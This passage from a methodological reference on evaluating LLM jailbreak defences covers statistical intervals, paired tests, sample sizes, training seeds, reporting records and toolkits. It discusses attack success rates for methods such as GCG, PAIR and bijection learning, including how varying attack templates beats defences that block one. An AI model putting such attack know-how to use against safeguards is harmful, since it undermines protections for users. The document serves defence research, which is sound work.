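The developers' objection is weaker for settings that an undefended model could also use, such as a low temperature. Running the defended and undefended models under both the common settings (protocol A) and the recommended settings (protocol B) produces the two-by-two table again. Reporting both columns answers the objection and keeps the comparison matched within each column.

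A defence's recommended configuration can be ambiguous. *DoubtProbe* includes both the original Self-Reminder system prompt and an optimised version from the official code. Comparing against only the weaker version would have made any new method look better.

Tuning raises the same problem, because a new defence usually gets weeks of adjustment by its developers while its rivals run once with default settings. The remedy is to give every method a similar number of trials on development prompts that are not in the test. Lowet and Kurzeja did something like this for refusal steering, an older method that pushes a model's activations towards refusal. There is no natural setting for how hard to push, so they searched for the best one before comparing refusal steering with their own method. Zloczower and colleagues treated their defences less evenly. For four of them, they chose among configurations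 by checking harmfulness and capability on validation data, but for the other two they took the final checkpoint.

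## Uncertainty and the number of samples needed

Even a perfectly matched comparison gives a slightly different result on each run. A drop in ASR counts as evidence only if it is larger than this variation, but few jailbreak papers check whether it is. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success* (2025) lists three years of papers that evaluate attacks by ASR, and only about 5% of them include statistical tests.

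### Where the variation comes from

Papers that do report uncertainty usually give an interval calculated from how much results vary between requests. This interval accounts for only some of the sources of random variation.

| Source of chance | Covered by an interval over requests? |
|---|---|
| Which requests the evaluator chose | Yes, for new requests of the same kind |
| Sampling of responses | Yes, if each request gets its own random draw |
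| Attack seed | Yes, if the attack runs separately for each request; no, if one attack prompt serves them all |
| Training seed of the defence | No |
| Judge | Random slips, yes; a consistent bias, no |

The interval accounts for randomness that affects each request separately, but not for randomness that all the requests share. For example, if a defence's training run happens to go well, the ASR falls across the whole dataset, and the spread between requests doesn't show that another run might have gone worse.

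*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation from choosing requests "data noise" and the variation from sampling responses "prediction noise". An evaluator can measure prediction noise by rerunning the same requests and reduce it by averaging the results. However, rerunning the same 100 requests does not show how the results would have differed with another 100.

Monteuuis and colleagues found that the ASR usually varied by at most 20 percentage points across five attack seeds, but by 50 points for one version of Best-of-N. They attribute part of this variation to their set of ten prompts. They consider the seed unimportant for ranking attacks, but advise averaging over at least three seeds when the ASR itself matters, as it does when a paper reports the size of a gain.

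Even the first "yes" in the table has limits, because real users' requests don't come from the same simple distribution as a benchmark's. Beyer and colleagues point out that uncertainty about real-world robustness is therefore probably much larger than any interval indicates.

### Intervals for a single rate

Beyer and colleagues give a 95% interval of about 42% to 58% for 75 successes in 150 requests. This is a Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains every true rate that an exact binomial test would not reject. If the true rate were 41.7%, the chance of 75 or more successes would be 2.5%, and if it were 58.3%, the chance of 75 or fewer would be 2.5%. If the requests are independent, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but they are usually wider than they need to be.

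The Wilson interval is an approximation that is usually narrower. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $n$ requests, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Many papers instead use the simpler textbook formula, $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution.

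| Successes in 100 requests | Textbook formula | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 12 | 5.6% to 18.4% | 7.0% to 19.8% | 6.4% to 20.0% |
| 20 | 12.2% to 27.8% | 13.3% to 28.9% | 12.7% to 29.2% |

The textbook formula fails in the first two rows. With no successes in 100 requests, it gives an interval of zero width, and with two, the interval includes negative success rates.

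Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, also did poorly. Wilson intervals did well, as did a simple Bayesian method that starts by treating all rates as equally likely.

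The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it can be larger for a good defence, whose rate is near 0. If the true ASR is 2%, a test on 100 requests will record no successes 13% of the time. The textbook interval is then 0% to 0%, so it misses the true rate in at least 13% of tests.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the textbook formula with large question sets in mind, and suggests at least 1,000 questions for new evaluations. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the formula works with thousands of questions, so the disagreement is mostly about sample size. Common jailbreak datasets have only 100 to 500 prompts, according to Beyer and colleagues, so the Wilson interval is the better default here.

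Clopper-Pearson is the better choice when a claim needs guaranteed coverage. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that act on the input, gives Wilson intervals for its rates, several of which are near 0 or 1, and a Clopper-Pearson bound for defences certified by a vote. If all $N$ votes agree, the lower bound on the probability of that verdict is $0.025^{1/N}$. This exceeds one half only with six or more votes, so five unanimous votes can't establish that the system would give the same verdict more often than not.

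### Comparing two systems on the same requests

Suppose 20 of 100 requests succeed against the undefended model and 12 against the defended system. If the two runs used separate samples of requests, the standard error of the 8-point gain would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20\times0.80}{100}+\frac{0.12\times0.88}{100}}\approx0.052$$

This gives an approximate 95% interval from −2 to 18 points. Newcombe's method, which builds the interval from two Wilson intervals, gives nearly the same result. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with a defence that has no effect.

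But a well-designed comparison uses the same requests in both runs. Some requests are easier to jailbreak than others, whichever system receives them, and comparing the systems request by request removes much of this variation. The table shows two ways in which the totals of 20 and 12 could arise.

| Outcome for the request | Few reversals | More reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Broken in both runs | 10 | 6 |
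| Broken only without the defence | 10 | 14 |
| Broken only with the defence | 2 | 6 |
| Broken in neither run | 78 | 74 |
| p-value, McNemar's exact test | 0.04 | 0.12 |

McNemar's test ignores the requests that had the same outcome in both runs. In the "few reversals" column, that leaves 12 requests. If the defence had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2:

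$$p=2\times\frac{\binom{12}{0}+\binom{12}{1}+\binom{12}{2}}{2^{12}}=\frac{158}{4096}\approx0.04$$

With 14 and 6, the same calculation on 20 coin tosses gives a p-value of about 0.12. A researcher using the usual threshold of 0.05 would therefore call the gain significant in one case but not the other, although both papers would report 20% and 12%. The p-value could be as low as 0.008, if the defence never made a request easier to break, or as high as 0.22, if no request was broken in both runs.

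An interval for the gain is more informative than a p-value alone. Miller calculates it from the difference between the two results for each request, which gives roughly 1 to 15 points when there are few reversals and −1 to 17 when there are more. Bowyer and colleagues found that such intervals are also too narrow in small samples, and recommend a Bayesian version that accounts for the pairing.

### Why request-level results matter

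Two percentages are not enough to run McNemar's test. Beyer and colleagues ran into this problem when they re-examined Guan and colleagues' claim that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was better than existing models at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. They had to estimate the counts for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by measuring pixels in a published chart.

On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, o1 responded correctly to 232 and Claude to 222. Beyer and colleagues treated these as independent samples and got a p-value of about 0.12. Both models received the same prompts, so a paired test would have been possible with the individual results. McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.002 if all 18 of o1's errors were among Claude's 28, and about 0.18 if none were. The chart doesn't show how many errors the models shared, so it can't be used to determine which value is closer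 to the true one.

On the 313 harmful StrongREJECT prompts, o1 responded safely to 274 and Claude to 247 according to an automated judge, a difference with a p-value of about 0.004. Human labels gave 92% and 90%, and a p-value of about 0.38. The judge had underestimated Claude's safety by more than it underestimated o1's, an error that no interval over requests would reveal. (Beyer and colleagues consider Guan and colleagues' overall findings sound, because they also rest on larger internal datasets.)

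If a defence paper publishes an identifier and both systems' labels for each request, readers can run a paired test. Otherwise they have to use an unpaired test, which will usually miss more real gains.

### Several responses to each request

Sampling each of 100 requests ten times produces 1,000 labels, but they are not independent. Suppose 20 requests succeed every time and 80 never do. The nine extra responses to each request add no information, so the textbook margin of error is still about 8 points in each direction. Entering $n=1{,}000$ into the formula would wrongly shrink it to 2.5 points.

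Real requests are rarely so predictable. For $n$ requests with $K$ responses each, Miller splits the variance of the average rate into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a request's probability of success, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single response to that request. More responses per request shrink only the second part. In Miller's example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\mathrm{Var}(x)=1/12$ and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]=1/6$. Two responses per request then reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of responses can reduce it by more than two thirds.

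Ten responses to each of 100 such requests give the same precision as single responses to 250 requests. Treating them as 1,000 independent responses makes the confidence interval half as wide as it should be. Extra responses to the same request add even less precision if the model is consistent, and in Larsen's tests a single response usually matched the majority.

The simplest correct method is to average the labels within each request and treat the 100 averages as the data. To compare two systems, the analyst subtracts one average from the other for each request and calculates a confidence interval from the 100 differences. An any-of-ten rate needs no averaging because each request already has a single outcome, broken or not. Wilson intervals and McNemar's test therefore apply directly with $n=100$.

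Clustered standard errors do the same job and also handle unequal numbers of responses. If $s_{i,c}$ is label $i$ for request $c$, $\bar s$ the overall average and $N$ the total number of labels, the clustered error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i(s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

Adding up the deviations within each request before squaring them accounts for the similarity between results from the same request. The same method works for other groups of related results, such as one request sent through nine attacks or translated into several languages. Miller found that the clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one on MGSM, a maths test that asks each question in ten languages, and three times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage.

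However, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals are still too narrow in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster had the right coverage.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce sampling noise. In the same example, greedy decoding turns every probability above one half into 1 and every other into 0. The variance between requests triples from $1/12$ to $1/4$, so the total variance is the same as with a single sampled response, but the evaluator can no longer reduce it by averaging several responses per request.

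### How many requests are enough

An evaluator can estimate the necessary number of requests before running anything. Let $b$ be the share of requests expected to break only without the defence, $c$ the share expected to break only with it, and $\delta=b-c$ the gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level, with one response per request, Miller's sample-size formula becomes approximately

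$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(b+c-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

The table compares this number with the number needed for each system if the two runs use different requests. "Reversals" are requests that jailbreak the model only when the defence is on.

| True change in ASR | Different requests | Same requests, 6% reversals | Same requests, 2% reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 20% | 79 | 55 | 40 |
| 20% to 12% | 326 | 238 | 140 |
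| 24% to 20% | 1,680 | 778 | 385 |

The 100 requests in JailbreakBench are enough to detect a 20-point gain but far too few to detect the real 4-point gain in the opening example, even with pairing and few reversals. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small datasets make research faster and cheaper and are adequate when the effect is large. But papers also use these datasets to rank defences that differ by a few points, and the datasets are too small for that.

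In one example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference requires 969 questions, but the calculation contains an error. With the stated correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, the variance of the differences is $1/12$, not $1/9$, so the answer should be 727. In another of Miller's examples, which uses 198 questions and needs the same correction, increasing the number of responses per question from one to ten lowers the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to 7.

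### Training seeds

When a defence retrains the model, the random seed affects the order of the training data and sometimes the starting values of the new weights. Two runs of the same recipe can therefore produce models that differ in safety. Testing one of these models on more requests would measure its safety more precisely, but would not show how safe a model from another run would be.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured this variation for ordinary fine-tuning, with no defence involved. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each. They did each run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Including further runs on answers written by the Llama model itself, they saved 150 models and tested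 them on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench.

Llama trained on Dolly for four passes answered 73% of unsafe requests with one training seed and 82% with another. A paper with one training run per system could have reported this 9-point gap as the effect of a defence. This gap was the largest among many comparisons, so it isn't typical. It also includes sampling noise, because the models responded at temperature 0.7, but models trained with different seeds also varied at temperature 0.

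Despite this variation, the main finding held for every combination of model and dataset, all of which became substantially more harmful after fine-tuning. Smaller effects were less certain. For example, the fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with a single model might have concluded the opposite.

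For a training defence, each seed is one observation of the method. Suppose the undefended model has an ASR of 20%, and five training runs of the defence give 10%, 12%, 13%, 17% and 18%. The average is 14%, and the 95% interval from the five runs is about 10% to 18%. The method's expected gain is therefore about 6 points, while a paper that reported only the best run would claim 10. This interval reflects variation between training seeds but not the choice of requests, so the paper needs to report both kinds of uncertainty. If the comparison includes neutral training as a control, the control needs several seeds too.

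A developer who plans to release one checkpoint can reasonably ask only how safe that checkpoint is. But if the developer picked it because it had the lowest of five ASRs, some of its advantage is probably luck, and only a test on new requests will show how much. For large models, it is fair to object that extra training runs are expensive. Fraser and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider whether five runs of one model would be more useful than single runs of five models. Seeds also matter for attacks that involve training, as Qi and colleagues' reruns of RepNoise and TAR showed.

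### Many defences and many configurations

The 5% threshold applies to a single test. Suppose a paper compares 15 useless defences with the same undefended model. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one defence would differ significantly from the baseline would be $1-0.95^{15}$, or 54%. In practice the tests are not independent, because they share a baseline. If the baseline's ASR happens to be high in that run, all 15 defences will look better than they are, so extra responses from the undefended model are worth collecting.

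The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives $0.05/15\approx0.003$. The p-value of 0.04 from the worked example would no longer count as significant. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/15$, the next with $0.05/14$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

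A correction for multiple comparisons is unnecessary if a claim requires every test to succeed. Guan and colleagues' claim about o1 is an example, since it required better results on both harmful and harmless requests. But a paper that tests ASR on nine attacks and highlights the one with a significant drop needs a correction.

Tuning on the test set creates the same problem, but it is harder to see because papers usually leave out the failed attempts. Suppose a researcher tries 20 configurations of a defence on 100 requests, and all of them have a true ASR of 15%. If their results varied independently, the lowest of the 20 would be about 9% on average. The researcher would report a 6-point improvement from tuning that had achieved nothing. Using the same requests for every configuration makes the results more alike, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. A confidence interval around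 the 9% wouldn't correct the bias, since it is calculated as if only that configuration had been tested.

The remedy is to choose the configuration on development requests and then test it once on held-out requests. If there are too few requests to split, researchers can at least report how many configurations they tried and the results for each.

An evaluator who tests only one configuration of an attack may miss much of the risk. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), the best of three prompt templates for PAIR succeeded on 69% of requests to Mistral 7B, while at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. A defence could block the best template but not the other two. To detect this, an evaluator can fix the list of templates in advance, run all of them on both systems, and report each template's success rate along with the share of requests on which at least one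 succeeded.

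## Reporting a defence evaluation so that others can repeat it

Readers can check a claimed gain only if they know what the researchers ran, and papers often leave too much out. When MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, built a jailbreak benchmark from published attacks, its researchers could not reproduce some of the attack success rates in the original papers (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). The possible explanations they give include different definitions of success, judges, models and evaluation settings. Several of these had changed at once, so they couldn't tell which one mattered.

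### What to record about a run

Model names are often less precise than they look. Maple and colleagues planned not to test any model that had helped create their attack prompts, since those prompts might work unusually well on it. After the run they found that they had missed one. One attack had used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to create its prompts, and the tested models included Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo, which is a hosting service's name for the same checkpoint in an 8-bit format. They now plan to compare checkpoints instead of service names.

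They kept the model in the results, disclosed the overlap and calculated how much it could matter. Let $R$ be the model's unsafe-response rate over 11 equally weighted attacks. If the affected attack succeeded every time, removing it would lower the rate by

$$R-\frac{11R-1}{10}=\frac{1-R}{10}$$

At $R=20\%$ that is 8 points. They could do this calculation only because they had recorded which model helped with which attack, and few papers are this open about a mistake.

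A dataset's name is also not enough to identify the prompts used in an evaluation. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolkit for testing jailbreaks, lists HarmBench as having 520 prompts. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* puts the full set at 400, and Luo and Han used 200 HarmBench requests in their follow-up test. Beyer and colleagues found that many papers use only part of a dataset and don't properly explain how they chose that part. A list of request identifiers makes clear which prompts were used.

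An attack's budget also needs a definition. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, found that a "step" is one round of optimisation in GCG but one query to the target model in TAP. They therefore counted each change a helper model makes to a prompt as one step and allowed 50 steps, but still had to give GCG its own limit of 500. Even with these limits, Generation Exploitation got 50 responses per request, while the other attacks were scored on one.

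To repeat an evaluation, others need to know more about the judge than its scoring instructions. In *PANDAGUARD*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the same instructions and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.41 and 0.45 for the three pairs of models.

The table is a record for an invented defence called SafeNote, which adds a short safety reminder to the system prompt. A real record would give the version and revision numbers in full.

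| Item | Entry for SafeNote | Reason to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct; source and revision | One name can cover several versions |
| Defence | SafeNote 1.2; best of six wordings on 40 development requests | Readers need to know how much tuning took place |
| Chat template | Developer's template, file attached; date fixed at 1 September 2026 | Some templates insert the current date |
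| System prompt | Baseline: 60 neutral tokens. Defended: the 60-token reminder. Both attached | Any system prompt can change the ASR |
| Decoding | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9, top-k off, repetition penalty 1.0 | Libraries fill in values that a script omits |
| Seeds | Attack: 11. Responses: 1 to 5 | Others can rerun the same draws |
| Length and stopping | 2,048 new tokens; stop at end-of-turn token; 4 baseline and 6 defended responses reached the cap | A cap can hide harmful text |
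| Precision and software | BF16; vLLM version; batches of up to 32; batch-invariant kernels off | Rounding can change greedy and sampled text |
| Hardware | One NVIDIA H100 | Rounding differs between GPUs |
| Attack | PAIR; code revision and helper model; separate search on each system; 20 target queries per request, then five responses to the final prompt | "Steps" differ between attacks |
| Judge | HarmBench classifier and revision; temperature 0; one verdict; reads the original request; 100 responses per system checked by hand | Judges disagree |
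| Requests | All 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors; 250 harmless XSTest prompts; identifiers attached | Dataset names are ambiguous |
| Exclusions and errors | No exclusions; two timeouts in the defended run, counted as failed attacks | Dropping cases can create a gain |
| Dates | 3 to 5 September 2026 | Hosted software changes |

The decoding row is the easiest to get wrong. A script that sets only the temperature takes the other decoding settings from the library or from a file supplied with the model, and an update can change them. The evaluator should print the values the software actually used and copy them into the record.

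### What four toolkits settle

A shared toolkit can fill in much of this record automatically. The next table compares four such toolkits as their papers describe them. HarmBench and JailbreakBench date from 2024, and the other two from 2025.

| Toolkit | What it fixes or saves | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Request list, greedy decoding, 512 tokens, trained classifier as judge | Add-on defences, over-refusal tests, choice among an attack's configurations |
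| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests, four target models and their system prompts, temperature 0, 150 tokens by default, judge, saved logs | How to search for attack prompts, sampled responses, longer answers |
| PandaGuard | One format for attacks, defences, models and judges; configuration files | The values in those files, over-refusal tests |
| AdversariaLLM | Corrected chat templates, all attack settings, every token ID sent to the model, computation used | Choice among 13 judges, number of samples, add-on defences |

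Papers need to give a toolkit's release or code revision as well as its name, because the settings behind a name can change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes JailbreakBench with Llama Guard as the judge, while Chao and colleagues' paper uses Llama 3 70B, probably because they describe different versions of the benchmark. Llama Guard missed far more successful jailbreaks than Llama 3 70B in Chao and colleagues' test, so "we used the JailbreakBench judge" could refer to two very different measurements.

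The PandaGuard toolkit comes with a large benchmark, PandaBench, which fixes more of the evaluation settings than the toolkit itself. Llama 3.1 8B is the helper model for every attack and defence that needs one, and an attack counts as successful only if the judge gives the maximum score of 10. One method may need a stronger helper than another, so Shen and colleagues go too far when they say that a common helper ensures that differences come only from the design of each method. Llama 3.1 8B is also one of the 49 models they test, which is the kind of overlap that Maple and colleagues tried to avoid.

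AdversariaLLM is the best starting point of the four for evaluating a training defence. It makes users choose the precision, warns them if their judge settings differ from the published ones, and separates the computation used to find a prompt from that used to sample responses. However, it doesn't yet support add-on defences such as SmoothLLM. PandaGuard does, but its users should add a test on harmless requests and save the token IDs.

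Many researchers still write their own code. Beyer and colleagues say that existing toolkits can be inflexible, unreliable and hard to learn, and that researchers get little credit for maintaining them. Custom code is reasonable for an unusual defence if the researchers publish the same record.

### What to release

The most useful file, and one of the smallest, has a row for every response, with the request identifier, the system, the seed, each judge's label, the length, and whether the response hit the cap or ended in an error. From this file a reader can calculate any version of ASR, run a paired test and check the paper's arithmetic. For example, Shen and colleagues report kappa values for agreement between a keyword rule and the three model judges as 0.071 to 0.126 in their text but 0.074 to 0.134 in their chart. They have released their results, so a reader should be able to find out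 which range is right.

The undefended baseline should be in the same file. The next group to test a defence on that model can then compare its own baseline with the published one before running any attacks. A mismatch is an early sign that the two set-ups differ.

Published configuration files should be the ones the software read during the run, because authors can introduce errors when they retype or shorten a file. The example in Shen and colleagues' paper lists a class called "RewriteDefender" as the attacker. This may be a slip or an odd name, but a reader can't tell which from the page.

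Stored responses are harder to release because some contain harmful instructions. Luo and Han publish their code but do not share harmful outputs. Maple and colleagues also withhold the attack prompts, the attack code and the details of their automated judge. They keep the complete records for authorised auditors and researchers, and one member organisation has reviewed the attack code. They treated each release decision as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm it could realistically cause.

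Their policy makes sense for a benchmark that developers might train against, but outside researchers can't repeat the benchmark without permission. Researchers who test a defence with public requests and a public judge have no comparable reason to hide the judge settings. They can publish the file of labels, keep the responses, and name a contact who will share the responses with other researchers under stated conditions.

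A group with no budget for a secure archive can do this. The authors can also publish a hash of each response, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone edits the text. A researcher who later gets access to the responses can then confirm that they are the ones the paper scored.

### Repeating, rescoring and replicating

"We reproduced the result" can describe three different checks.

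| Check | What stays the same | Problems it can find | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the run | Code, settings and requests | Missing settings, unstable results | Errors in the code |
| Rescoring stored responses | The responses | Judge errors, counting mistakes | Errors in generating the responses |
| Replicating with new code | The method as the paper describes it | Errors in the original code, reliance on undocumented details | Errors in the method itself |

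Repeating a run with the same seeds and a deterministic mode shows that the record is complete. Repeating it with new seeds also shows how much the result depends on chance. Neither catches a programming error, because both repeats use the same code.

*AdversariaLLM* shows how writing new code can uncover problems that someone rerunning the old code would have had no reason to suspect. Its corrections to token handling, including a fix for the white-space error described earlier, raised GCG's ASR by up to 28% on some models. The toolkit also replaces a common method of generating responses in batches. For Llama 3.1 8B under greedy decoding, the old method produced the same 256 tokens as running each prompt alone 19% of the time, compared with 71% for the replacement.

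Stored responses help to explain why a replication gives a different ASR. Suppose the original paper reports 10% for a defended system and a second group, using new code and a new judge, gets 30%. The second group can apply its judge to the original responses. If the rate is still about 10%, the judge is an unlikely cause, and the group should compare the two sets of token IDs next. If it rises to about 30%, the judge probably explains most of the difference. Without the original responses, the group would have to regenerate them before it could tell whether the code or the judge was responsible.

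### Commercial models that change or disappear

A hosted model can become unavailable in the middle of a study. Maple and colleagues selected ten models from one hosting service, but the service changed its offering soon afterwards and two of the ten never completed the evaluation. All ten had open weights, so another group with a copy of the weights could still run the missing two on its own hardware, which nobody outside the provider can do for a retired commercial model.

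Once a commercial model is no longer available, other researchers can check a result only by using the stored responses. They can rescore these with better judges, but they can't test a new attack or defence on the old model. Researchers who use a commercial model should therefore save every response in full, along with the exact model name that the service returned. They can also run the same comparison on one open model so that others can repeat it later.

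Providers may also change how they treat a particular customer. Luo and Han note that providers can apply stricter filters to accounts flagged for repeated policy violations, and a jailbreak evaluation produces many apparent violations. Besides alternating between the two systems, a researcher can send the same 20 or so baseline requests at the start and end of the study. A jump in the refusal rate on those requests would show that something changed.

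### Comparing two developers' figures

Developers often publish safety results for a new model in a system card, a report on its abilities, risks and safeguards. The jailbreak rates in two system cards can be compared only if both developers used the same requests, attacks, number of attempts, sampling settings and judge. Both must also have tested the same kind of system, since one rate may describe a model alone and the other a product with filters around it.

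Suppose one developer reports that 2% of responses were unsafe over ten attempts per request, and another reports that 10% of requests produced at least one unsafe response in ten attempts. The second model's share of unsafe responses could be anywhere from 1%, if each of those requests produced one unsafe response, to 10%, if all ten were unsafe. The first model's 2% lies inside that range, so readers can't tell which model is safer even if the evaluations match in every other way.

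Better reporting can't make results on private test sets repeatable. Beyer and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 built large over-refusal datasets that are not public, as did Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. An outsider can't tell which company's prompts were harder. A reader could hope to match only the results on public datasets, and even then would need the full record.

Third-party testing avoids most of these difficulties. The MLCommons benchmark tested eight models with the same requests, attacks and judge. The average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. But the benchmark covers only open models for now. Maple and colleagues left out closed models partly because the providers would see the private prompts and the providers' terms of service might forbid the testing.

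### Reporting several attack configurations

Even a complete record describes only the configurations that the authors chose to run. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, a position paper from May 2026, argues that papers should report how an attack performs over a range of its settings. It proposes two measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best configuration with the average one:

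$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

A VSM of 0 means all configurations work equally well, and a value near 1 means the best one is far from typical. Union Coverage is the share of requests that at least one configuration breaks. It is the ensemble rate from the start of this reference, applied to an attack's settings.

The clearest result comes from 36 configurations of the bijection learning attack on Mistral 7B. The best configuration succeeded on 81 of 100 requests, but the mean success rate was only 15.94%, so the VSM was $(81-15.94)/81=0.80$. The headline figure of 81% therefore overstated the average configuration's success about fivefold. Union Coverage was 100%, so each of the 19 requests that the best configuration failed on was broken by at least one other.

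Both measures depend heavily on the choice of configurations. For PAIR on Mistral 7B, the paper reports a VSM of 0.425 over three prompt templates with one, two or three rounds each. With only the three-round results, the mean ASR rises from 39.7% to 59% and the VSM falls to 0.145, although the best ASR is 69% in both cases. An author could therefore raise the VSM just by adding settings that nobody expects to work.

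Union Coverage makes 36 attempts, one with each configuration, so some of the extra successes may come from repeated sampling or judge errors. Comparing it with 36 runs of the best configuration would show how much the variety of configurations adds.

The idea also works well for defences if the evaluator runs the same configurations on both systems. In this invented example, a defence completely blocks one of three templates and slightly weakens the other two.

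| | Undefended model | Defended system |
|---|---|---|
| Template A | 60% | 0% |
| Template B | 50% | 45% |
| Template C | 40% | 36% |
| Mean ASR | 50% | 27% |
| VSM | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Union Coverage | 80% | 70% |

Testing only template A would show a gain of 60 points. An attacker who can try all three templates still succeeds on 70% of requests, so the gain against that attacker is 10 points. The VSM rises even though the system has become safer, so it shouldn't be used as a safety score. It is also undefined if the defence stops every configuration.

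A defence has settings of its own, such as a filter's threshold. The gain and the over-refusal rate are more useful when reported separately for each setting, because users normally get one setting at a time and a union over settings would describe a system that nobody runs. If the gain is 20 points at one threshold and 5 at those on either side, a developer will probably have trouble maintaining the 20-point gain.

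### Objections to stricter standards

Beyer and colleagues recommend larger datasets, documentation of any subsets used, standard and well-documented implementations, and comparisons at a fixed attack effort or success rate. They want defence papers to report over-refusal alongside safety. For scoring, they recommend using several judges, checking by hand, and sampling responses instead of relying on greedy decoding alone. They also present arguments against their own position, some of which are strong.

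The most practical objection is the amount of compute required. By default, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes through the model for each request, so attacking two systems on 100 requests takes about 51 million. PandaBench used over 3 billion tokens. A small group can't work at that scale, but much of what is missing from papers takes very little compute or effort to add. The run record is a page of text, and measuring over-refusal takes one response per harmless prompt. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* points out that researchers have often already run several configurations to choose the one they report. They can publish the rest. Beyer and colleagues also found that GCG achieves substantial success rates with far fewer steps than its default, so a group with little compute can use the same smaller attack budget for both systems and state it.

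Small studies are also valuable. Beyer and colleagues cite a paper that showed convincingly, with only 50 requests, that attacks adapted to each model can succeed very often. Other researchers found that they could closely predict a model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with more than 15,000 questions, from its answers to 100 carefully chosen ones. That method worked because of how the questions were chosen, so it doesn't justify using an arbitrary set of 100 jailbreak requests. Researchers who run a small defence study to look for a large effect can choose the requests before seeing any results and publish their identifiers.

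When everyone uses the same test, developers can tune their defences to it. R2D2, a defence that trains a model against GCG, also held up fairly well against AutoDAN, which aims for the same target responses, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on those targets. A standard test with only GCG and AutoDAN would have made R2D2 look far more robust than it was. MLCommons keeps its attack set secret to guard against such tuning. A small group can similarly set aside some requests and one attack of a different kind until the defence is final, then run them once and publish the result whatever it is.

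The last objection, that machine learning often progresses despite bad measurements, is less convincing for defences. Beyer and colleagues note that image generation advanced quickly even though researchers had criticised its standard metrics for bias and for disagreeing with human perception. But anyone can see when generated images improve, whereas a defence's weakness stays hidden until someone finds the right attack. Research on attacks against image classifiers is a closer comparison, and Beyer and colleagues blame its slow progress partly on faulty evaluations that hid which defences worked. Researchers with a small budget can reduce that risk by publishing what others need to attack their defence, including the code, the configuration files and, for a training defence, the weights.
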